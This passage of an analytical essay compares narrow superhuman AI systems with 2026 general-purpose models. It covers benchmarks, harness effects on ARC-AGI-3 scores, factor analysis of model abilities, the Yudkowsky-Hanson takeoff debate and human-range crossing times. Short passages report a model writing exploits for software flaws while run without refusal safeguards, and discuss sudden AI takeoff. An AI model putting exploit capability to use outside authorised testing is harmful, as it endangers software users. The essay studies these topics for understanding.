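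Carlsen's weakness against engines doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow either. It shows that human chess skill has a low ceiling, but generality is about how many different things someone can learn. Carlsen can also drive, cook and learn a newly invented game. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a better argument than his remark about Turing machines, because evolution can't have specifically prepared people to invent chess.

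The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Many definitions would count a system as general if it could quickly learn to beat people at every human task, even if its makers called it something else. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the learning ability as general and only the resulting skills as specialized.

### What "no free lunch" proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also support their case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, all methods of searching for the best solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A similar result holds for prediction.

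Suppose a light is either on or off each day, and a program uses its record for three days to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-day records. If the light has been on for three days, it can either stay on or go off on the fourth. A program that predicts that patterns will continue is right in the first case, and a program that predicts the opposite is right in the second. Each program is likewise right about one of the two possible outcomes after each of the eight possible three-day beginnings, so each gets 8 of the 16 records right.

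The result depends on counting every record equally. In real life, a light that has been on for three days is often one that somebody leaves on, so the program that expects patterns to continue will usually win. A learner can therefore be better than its rivals at every problem people care about, but it must then be worse at problems nobody will ever meet. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids the tie by giving simple environments more weight.

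The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on every conceivable problem. It gives specialists no advantage either, since AlphaFold's method does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a specialist will beat a generalist at protein folding.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share shrinks toward zero. That follows if the tasks are unrelated, but a thousand human tasks have a lot in common, including language and arithmetic, so the energy a system uses on one can help with others.

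Whether specialists outperform generalists therefore has to be tested, and Gato's results are mixed. The Atari specialist, which had plenty of recordings to learn from, beat a generalist of the same size. But on the new stacking task, with only 500 real demonstrations, the network already trained on a broad range of tasks did far better than the one trained from scratch. Specialization may help most when data are plentiful and the network is small. Protein structures are expensive to measure, so a future generalist could have an advantage there if something it learned elsewhere proved useful, but Gato's results don't show that it would.

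## Do today's general-purpose models break with the earlier pattern?

DeepMind's Gato could do hundreds of tasks, but its developers had to retrain it to add another. The models that companies sell in late 2026 attempt a new task as soon as a user describes it. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, writes software, proves theorems, transcribes sheet music and fills in online forms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores on more than 30 tests.

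Today's leading general-purpose models are about equally broad. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used index of test results in November 2026 with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put an updated Astra, GPT-6.2, in second place. Fable did better at physics reasoning and factual knowledge, and Astra at scientific computing, building 3D scenes and planning a robot's actions. Neither Stockfish nor AlphaFold could have attempted any of these tests.

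In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models' breadth already amounts to general intelligence, which a pocket calculator lacks despite being superhuman at sums. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes their case, including the point that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments, much as Chollet had argued about chess, that the same behavior is weaker evidence in a machine, which could in principle be copying from a huge list of stored answers. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how new the tasks in these tests are.

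### Mathematics, hacking and persuasion

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and the later GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set in September 2026.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the answers to 28 of the original 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro's results give no sign that this access helped it. The model solved 55% of the problems that Epoch had kept secret and 25% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance.

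One model did the work, without retraining for each problem. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. Any single mathematician would probably do far worse, because the problems come from many specialties. But a team of specialists with time and computers would be much harder to beat.

Unsolved problems set a higher human baseline, because a model has to do better than everyone who has worked on them. For more than a decade, the best result on one famous question was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI says Astra helped lower it to 186, though people may have done some of that work.

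Results on hacking tests suggest that models do better on familiar tasks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Both might have read about these flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may simply be harder to exploit, but familiarity probably explains a good part of Astra's perfect score. During the second test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI gives no human baseline for either test, and it ran Astra without the safeguards that make the public version refuse such requests.

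Researchers have compared AI's persuasiveness with a proper human baseline. In an experiment reported in June 2026, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. The researchers credit "frontier AI systems", in the plural, so the result doesn't establish that one unmodified model is more persuasive than experts at everything. The canvassers also all came from one firm, so the result doesn't show that AI outperforms the best human fundraisers.

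An older model did much worse against strong opponents. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. The model had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 participants.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the harness

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, is a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out what each action does and what the goal is. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, and The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the time.

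ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra from September, 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model got both scores, but with different harnesses, the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and sends the model's move back.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness that ARC Prize was using in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

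OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and summarized the earlier part of a long record instead of deleting it, a technique called compaction. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. These are Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

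| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to reason in visible text, which the harness can keep.

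News stories often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a very large gain for two models released a few months apart.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

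A harness can also contain a solution worked out by people, which would make the score misleading. When researchers gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a hand-crafted harness, it scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, much as Deep Blue's circuits were useless outside chess. Astra's harness contains no such knowledge of the games, and OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

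### How well do people do on it?

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The score depends on both whether a player succeeds and how many actions they take.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This puts Astra well above typical players, but doesn't show that it is superhuman in the strict sense, because nobody compared it with the best puzzle players.

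People were also far cheaper. Testers received about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, while Astra's best run cost $18,817. A person would have to complete more than 1,000 games to cost that much, and the test has far fewer.

In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict where patrols would go. Each program was a small narrow system built by a general-purpose model, whereas IBM's engineers had built Deep Blue themselves. A year earlier, one could still have argued that people had to build such specialized tools.

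ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, so they leave out much of what makes unfamiliar work hard, such as deciding what counts as success.

### Is there one ability behind many scores?

If a model's scores all reflect a single underlying ability, a high score on one test is evidence of how the model will perform on untested tasks. If the scores reflect many separate skills, the model is closer to a collection of narrow systems. Psychologists use factor analysis to investigate this question in people, and researchers have applied the same method to models.

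Suppose many models take three tests, in mathematics, coding and law. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that scores on one predict scores on the other perfectly, and 0 means they don't predict them at all. These numbers are made up:

| | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Coding | | 0.48 |

The simplest theory is that each score depends on one common ability plus something specific to the test. If so, the correlation between two tests is the product of their "loadings", which are their correlations with the common ability. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.6 for law fit this table exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that the common ability accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics and 36% for law.

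Checking the theory requires at least four tests, because some set of loadings will fit almost any positive correlations among three. If a fourth test, of vision, correlates 0.45 with mathematics, its loading must be 0.5, so it should correlate 0.40 with coding and 0.30 with law. If it instead correlates 0.70 with law, one common ability isn't enough to explain the scores.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a large analysis of this kind in 2024, covering 591 language models and 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models scored higher on this factor. But many publicly available models are modified copies of a few originals, so 591 models provide much less evidence than 591 unrelated people would.

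Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds a single ability into its calculations. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the score as

1/(1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

This closely resembles the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the model's opponent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can compare models that never took the same tests, and Genewein and colleagues consider it a sound basis for extrapolating progress. But it assumes a common ability, so the index alone can't be evidence that one exists.

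Greg Burnham of Epoch AI checked the assumption in 2025 with a related technique that finds the main patterns in a table of scores. The strongest pattern was a general one that closely matched the index. The second strongest separated models good at long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it so strongly.

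Burnham also raised the main objection, that developers may be working on every benchmark at once. A company with more money can buy more training data for mathematics, law and coding, and its models will then improve at all three even if training on one does nothing for the others. Scores also rise together when benchmarks partly test the same thing, such as long chains of reasoning in written English.

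The common pattern is also harder to see among the best models. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes results for five models on several tests. Scores on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, correlate at 0.96 with scores on a test of scientific computing, but only at about 0.5 with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra was the best at mathematics but scored lowest of the four models with a reported score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Five models are far too few to estimate these correlations reliably. Comparing only the strongest models also hides a common factor, just as height predicts little about performance among professional basketball players.

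The correlation is real, but its cause remains uncertain. Correlations between finished models can't establish that cause. Doing so would take a transfer experiment like the one Reed and colleagues did with Gato, but on a much larger scale.

### Chess without an engine

Language models used without other software are still poor at some tasks that narrow systems mastered long ago. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, which had to choose their moves without an engine. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1200, the level of a casual player.

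Language models have improved enormously since then, so a rating of 1200 is probably much too low for today's best models. But even one as strong as Carlsen would hardly ever beat Stockfish.

Skill at chess hasn't consistently risen with general ability either. In 2024 a blogger known as Dynomight had several language models play Stockfish on its weakest setting. Nearly all of them, including some of the newest, lost every game, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an older OpenAI model, won all of its games. The amount and form of chess in a model's training may matter more to its chess skill than its ability at other things.

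### Skills that developers add one at a time

Companies still put a lot of work into particular skills. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments". It also trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals use for slides and spreadsheets. Some improvements look like the result of work on a specific weakness. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of transcribing sheet music, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 94.6% to 96.0%. Better general vision could also explain the jump in music, since GPT-6 Astra also improved at locating items on a computer screen.

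Specialized versions are still useful. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a version for lawyers, Astra for Law, beat the ordinary model on a legal test. OpenAI also offers approved customers a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. But both are adaptations of a model that can already read a contract or a program, whereas AlphaZero had to learn each game from scratch.

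Even in their strongest fields, the models are less reliable than their best scores suggest. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 91% per attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). More likely, the model gets many questions right every time and some wrong almost every time. A company can plan around these consistent failures if it knows which questions cause them, but it usually doesn't know.

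The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that a language model's ability at one task is normally a poor guide to its ability at similar ones, unlike a person's. It describes research at Apple in which models had to add up kiwis picked over three days. They did much worse when told that five of the kiwis were a bit small, which has no effect on the total. The essay also points out that most benchmarks measure only accuracy, so a model could score well and still fail on a slightly reworded question. The models Apple tested are now well out of date, so the results don't show that Astra would fail at the same sums, but the essay's criticism of benchmarks applies equally to new models.

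Open-ended research is a harder test than any set of questions with known answers. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. There were only two cases, the reviewers may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the agents failed to produce research that experts would accept, an ability that no benchmark score had measured.

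### Revenue and adoption

Deep Blue never went on sale, and Stockfish and AlphaFold's database are free. General-purpose models, by contrast, have become large businesses within a few years. OpenAI's chief financial officer said that the company's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure near $70 billion. Neither figure is audited, and annualized revenue, which scales a recent month or so up to a full year, can overstate what a growing company has earned.

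A single model also sells to very different customers. PYMNTS names two investment firms and Box, a document storage company, among the customers for Claude Fable 5.2. A chess computer would not have sold to such a range of businesses. Prices are also falling quickly. Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score on Artificial Analysis's index at about 15% of the cost per task.

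The effects on customers are harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures come from managers' own answers and were not audited.

Even $70 billion is only about 0.2% of American output, and many of OpenAI's customers are in other countries. Revenue also measures what customers pay rather than how much more they produce.

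### A difference of kind or degree?

The breadth of today's general-purpose models makes them different in kind from earlier narrow systems. Making Deep Blue a thousand times faster would have brought it no closer to reading a contract, while Astra attempts contracts, proofs and computer games with the same network. That difference would remain even if Astra were mediocre at all three.

Today's general-purpose models still depend on their designers, though much less than earlier systems did. Users can get useful work from a model on a task that its makers never considered, but the makers still choose which skills to train and build tests for those skills. A model that wrote its own tools for a maze game took over some of the designers' work, but nobody has shown that it can take over most of that work.

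Whether today's models break with the earlier pattern is hardest to judge on unfamiliar tasks. Older systems scored nothing on them, so Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 look like a difference in kind for small games with fixed rules. It is still unclear whether the same is true of open-ended work, and whether one general ability explains the scores. If the scores mostly reflect separate work on each field, progress will stop in any field where developers stop working, as it did for many narrow systems.

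So far, the economic use of today's models differs from that of earlier narrow systems in degree rather than in kind. No earlier narrow system brought in so much money from so many kinds of work, but the same cheap calculator chip already served every office that needed arithmetic. To differ in kind, models would have to take over the steps around a task as well as the task itself, and the flat profit figures suggest that this hasn't happened at most companies.

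## What can the record of narrow systems tell us about what comes next?

Machines have beaten people at one task after another since the 1940s, and none of the narrow ones turned out to be generally intelligent. Someone could reasonably conclude that the latest victories don't mean much either. In steps, this argument from precedent runs:

1. Machines that became superhuman at a task stayed narrow and had limited effects outside it.
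2. The superhuman abilities of today's general-purpose models belong to the same class.
3. These abilities are therefore weak evidence that superhuman general ability is near.

The conclusion is only that the record of narrow systems is weak evidence that superintelligence is near. This isn't evidence that it is far away, and someone could accept all three steps and still expect it soon for other reasons.

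A commenter on *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong discussion, disputed the view that AlphaGo was a big step toward general AI. The commenter pointed out that people could have made the same case when programs beat professionals at checkers or chess, because people then thought that searching through huge numbers of possibilities was the foundation of intelligence.

### Which systems count as precedents?

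The first premise is true of finished programs but much less true of the methods behind them. Deep Blue only played chess, but AlphaZero's approach spread from board games to matrix multiplication. Companies now train language models partly with reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used to improve AlphaGo. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that practice on problems with automatically checkable answers became a major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

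The premise also has a selection problem. A list of narrow superhuman systems can't include one that became general, because we would remove it. A fairer list would include every system that beat people at something, whether or not it later became general. Today's models would be on that list, and nobody knows yet how general they will become.

"Limited effects" depends on the list too, because automation as a whole probably mattered far more than any single machine.

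The second premise matters most, and a simple formula shows how much depends on it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time, given that it happened s times in n past cases:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Suppose we count ten superhuman systems, none of which soon led to general AI. The rule gives the next one a chance of 1/12, or about 8%. If we also count each of the 57 Atari games Agent57 was tested on as a separate case, the chance falls to 1/69, or about 1.4%. If we decide that general-purpose models are the first members of a new class, there are no past cases and the rule gives 1/2. That last figure only reflects our ignorance, and none of the three is a serious forecast. They differ only because we counted the cases differently.

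A better way to choose the class is to ask why the earlier systems stayed narrow. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could only take in positions from their own game. A model that accepts any written request doesn't have that limitation, so the second premise is wrong about the model as a whole.

The argument from precedent may still be right about a particular skill. If a company has a model practice on millions of mathematics problems that a computer can mark, the model may get good at mathematics for much the same reason that AlphaZero got good at chess. We could then infer little from its mathematics scores about how well it does work that is harder to mark. The argument is therefore strongest for skills that developers can train in the way they trained the narrow systems.

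### What the conquered tasks had in common

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said a problem is suitable for AI when it has a huge number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective to optimize, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go meets all three conditions, since the rules determine who won and let a computer simulate any game perfectly. Protein structures have no good simulator, but the Protein Data Bank supplied the data.

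Fast feedback matters as well. A neural network learns through many small corrections, and each one requires an attempt and a score. AlphaZero could play millions of chess games in a few hours, each with an undisputed result. Karpathy says the machine must be able to practice, meaning that it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a prediction. He claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people or machines can check the answers. The ideal task has five properties:

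- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The check closely tracks real quality.
- Answers can be ranked from better to worse, not just marked right or wrong.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score best, has worked on problems like this. A new diet is the opposite case. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that was good for people would take years. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

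His evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he also says that tests without the first four properties would have a hard time becoming popular. If researchers rarely build tests of tasks that are hard to check, the record contains few cases that could prove him wrong.

People can also make a task easier to check, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of test cases for a program. Biologists did this for protein prediction when they set up CASP and agreed on a score. More tasks may therefore be checkable in five years than are today, and much of the work of automating a job may be finding a way to score it.

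### Tasks that fit the pattern badly

Machines learned to write good high-school essays while the best Angry Birds players were still unbeaten. Angry Birds has a score, a perfect simulator and instant feedback, whereas teachers often disagree about history essays and nobody can mark one in a second. Judging only by these features, we would expect machines to have mastered the game first. They may not have because few companies would pay for a machine that plays it.

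The essay is the more serious exception, because language models learned to write mostly by predicting human text and didn't need a score for good writing. Karpathy allows for this, saying that tasks without automatic checks have to rely on imitation or on skills carried over from elsewhere. Imitation is enough to reach a respectable human level at many tasks.

It is less clear that imitation can take a machine past the best people. AlphaStar became a good StarCraft player through imitation alone, but it needed scored practice games to get near the top. Yet AI has outdone professional canvassers at raising money for charity, even though practicing with real donations is slow and expensive. Either the ability carried over from other training, or persuasion takes less practice than StarCraft.

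In other cases, machines scored well on a test without doing as well at the task it was meant to measure. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people did better than object-recognition models in real use, even though the models did well on the standard sets of photographs. Wei's example of an easy check has a similar weakness. He says any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works. But a layperson can't tell whether it will handle a million visitors or withstand a determined hacker.

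The shared features are a fair guide to where machines can become superhuman by practicing. They are much less useful for predicting where machines will become merely competent, and they can't be used to predict when either will happen.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

The most useful argument about what success at one task can show took place in October 2017, just after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve slowly, as knowledge and specialized parts from many companies accumulated. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter far more.

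In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) drew three conclusions that supported his side of the debate. The program improved after DeepMind discarded the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, without buying parts from a wider industry. Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without redesigning themselves. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go was a closed system suited to self-play.

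Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people in a range of fields. Computers sort lists better than any person, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people do from the same numbers. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that managing the complications is the hard part. He thought the best evidence about broad systems would come from broad systems, such as the human brain, and he conceded that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

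Yudkowsky's inference holds only if knowledge in other fields resembles knowledge of Go. Everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules, so a program with the rules and enough practice can rediscover it. But nobody can work out from first principles whether a new drug will damage the liver. Yudkowsky expected this reply. He noted that people had needed centuries to learn Go even though it was a closed system, and he doubted that facts about the outside world would slow down a machine that learned so much faster. A Go program could not test that prediction.

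AlphaFold 2 was a better test three years later, and it partly supported both men. A single network beat the tools that specialists had refined for decades, which favors Yudkowsky's view of design. But the network depended on laboratory measurements that self-play could not have replaced.

Hanson's inference assumes that broad ability requires many separate tools. If it does, we learn almost nothing about how many are left by finding one more. But he may have been too quick to dismiss AlphaGo Zero on these grounds. Its single network replaced AlphaGo's two and made random playouts unnecessary, so it did more than add a tool. A method that removes the need for other parts is at least slight evidence that strong systems can be simpler than they look.

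Yudkowsky also argued, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that small advances in method can produce large jumps in performance, since AlphaGo contained little new technology yet broke the trend in Go programs' strength. Brundage's figures on staff and hardware suggest that money explains a good part of AlphaGo's jump. Issawiki notes that Hanson's position doesn't depend on whether there was a jump, because a Go program has to be good at only one thing, unlike a city or a country.

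According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson would be influenced by single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or by evidence that the design of the human brain differs in important ways from that of other primate brains. He also suggested tracking how many American jobs machines take over.

General-purpose language models, which came later, don't fully fit either man's view. One kind of network now handles law, code and conversation, so it is much less specialized than Hanson's picture suggests. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Their makers still add training for particular skills, and the leading companies' models have remained similar in ability.

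### How long machines took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky counts his two years from programs that were already strong amateurs. He had long argued that the gap between the least and most able people is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, because all human brains have nearly the same design. If he is right, a machine that improved steadily would spend decades below human level and then pass from dull to brilliant very quickly.

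The research group AI Impacts checked this against history. For each task, its researchers chose a measure, decided what counted as beginner and top human performance, and looked for the first machine to reach each level.

| Task | Reached beginner level | Reached or passed the top level | Years between | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | The first date comes from an unsourced graph |
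| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Chinook never clearly surpassed Tinsley |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Early strengths are informed guesses |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | AlphaStar had not surpassed the best players |
| Labeling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Very few people took the test |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures how long machines took to get from a beginner's Elo rating, which it puts at 800, to a rating above the best human's (2902 against 2851). An unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, and *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* has an engine overtaking people in 2005. Ending the count at Deep Blue's victory in 1997 gives 40 years. The exact number is doubtful, but every reasonable choice of start and end points gives several decades.

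The other starting dates are no firmer. For checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies partly on a story that IBM's share price rose 15 points when the company showed shareholders an early program. The program had, however, beaten a future state champion by 1962. Korzekwa (2020) bases his date for beginner-level StarCraft play on private conversations with people who write programs for the game. His end date comes from AlphaStar's match against Komincz in StarCraft II, a different game from the 1998 original.

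Programs crossed the human range much faster in recognizing photographs. In the yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, a program had five guesses at what each picture showed. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A more practiced person in an earlier study scored 94.9%. The best program scored about 72% in 2010, 85% in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015.

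Programs crossed that range quickly, but it is unusually narrow. Nearly everyone can see what is in a photograph, so much of the difference between the five testers and the practiced one probably came from learning the contest's 1,000 categories. The speed also didn't come from a single large advance. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that the winning program of 2012 was less than ten years ahead of the trend, though that trend covered only two years.

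In medicine, the time AI takes to cross the range of human performance depends heavily on where that range begins. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that programs detecting eye damage caused by diabetes took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. The first program already caught 88% of cases, compared with 82% for the average eye doctor, but it raised more false alarms. In a later trial of seven programs on images from 23,724 American veterans, most did no better than human graders, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Programs may therefore still be crossing the human range in ordinary clinics.

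The sample also leans heavily toward games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports an attempt to extend it, but researchers had tested some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs became better than a beginner.

### Why general ability could cross at a different speed

AI Impacts' results are evidence that the range of human ability is not tiny, at least in games, and Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long machines would take to cross it. The results don't show whether the same is true of general ability. Training accounts for much of the range in chess, since a champion has practiced for decades and a beginner not at all. Every adult, however, has had a lifetime of practice at ordinary reasoning. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* suggests that general intelligence may behave differently for this reason.

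We also can't tell from differences between people how hard it is to improve a machine. Harmful mutations make some people worse at thinking than others, just as breaking a random part makes an engine run badly. That doesn't mean an engineer could easily turn a bad engine into a good one.

The number of years machines take to surpass humans at a task also isn't fixed by the task itself. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50% of chess engines' progress to faster computers. If people had spent ten times as much on chess machines in 1970, those machines would probably have surpassed the best human players in fewer years.

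Even if we knew exactly how long machines take to cross the human range in each task, we would not know how long they would take to cross it in all of them, because the crossings may start at different times. Suppose general ability consists of ten tasks, and machines take three years to cross the human range in each. If the crossings start together, the whole process takes three years. If each starts two years after the one before, it takes 21 years, and for most of that time machines are far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

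In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander considered whether a system might be better than humans at some parts of a single task and worse at others. A self-driving car may have much better reflexes than a person but cope worse with ice, and so look like a middling driver overall. He still found it surprising that such mixtures so often average out within the human range.

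Slow crossings don't guarantee a long wait, either. If machines need 30 years for each of the ten tasks but 29 of those years have already passed for every task, only one year remains. AI Impacts adds that past times would be a poor guide if machines began improving themselves, since people made the improvements in every case in the table.
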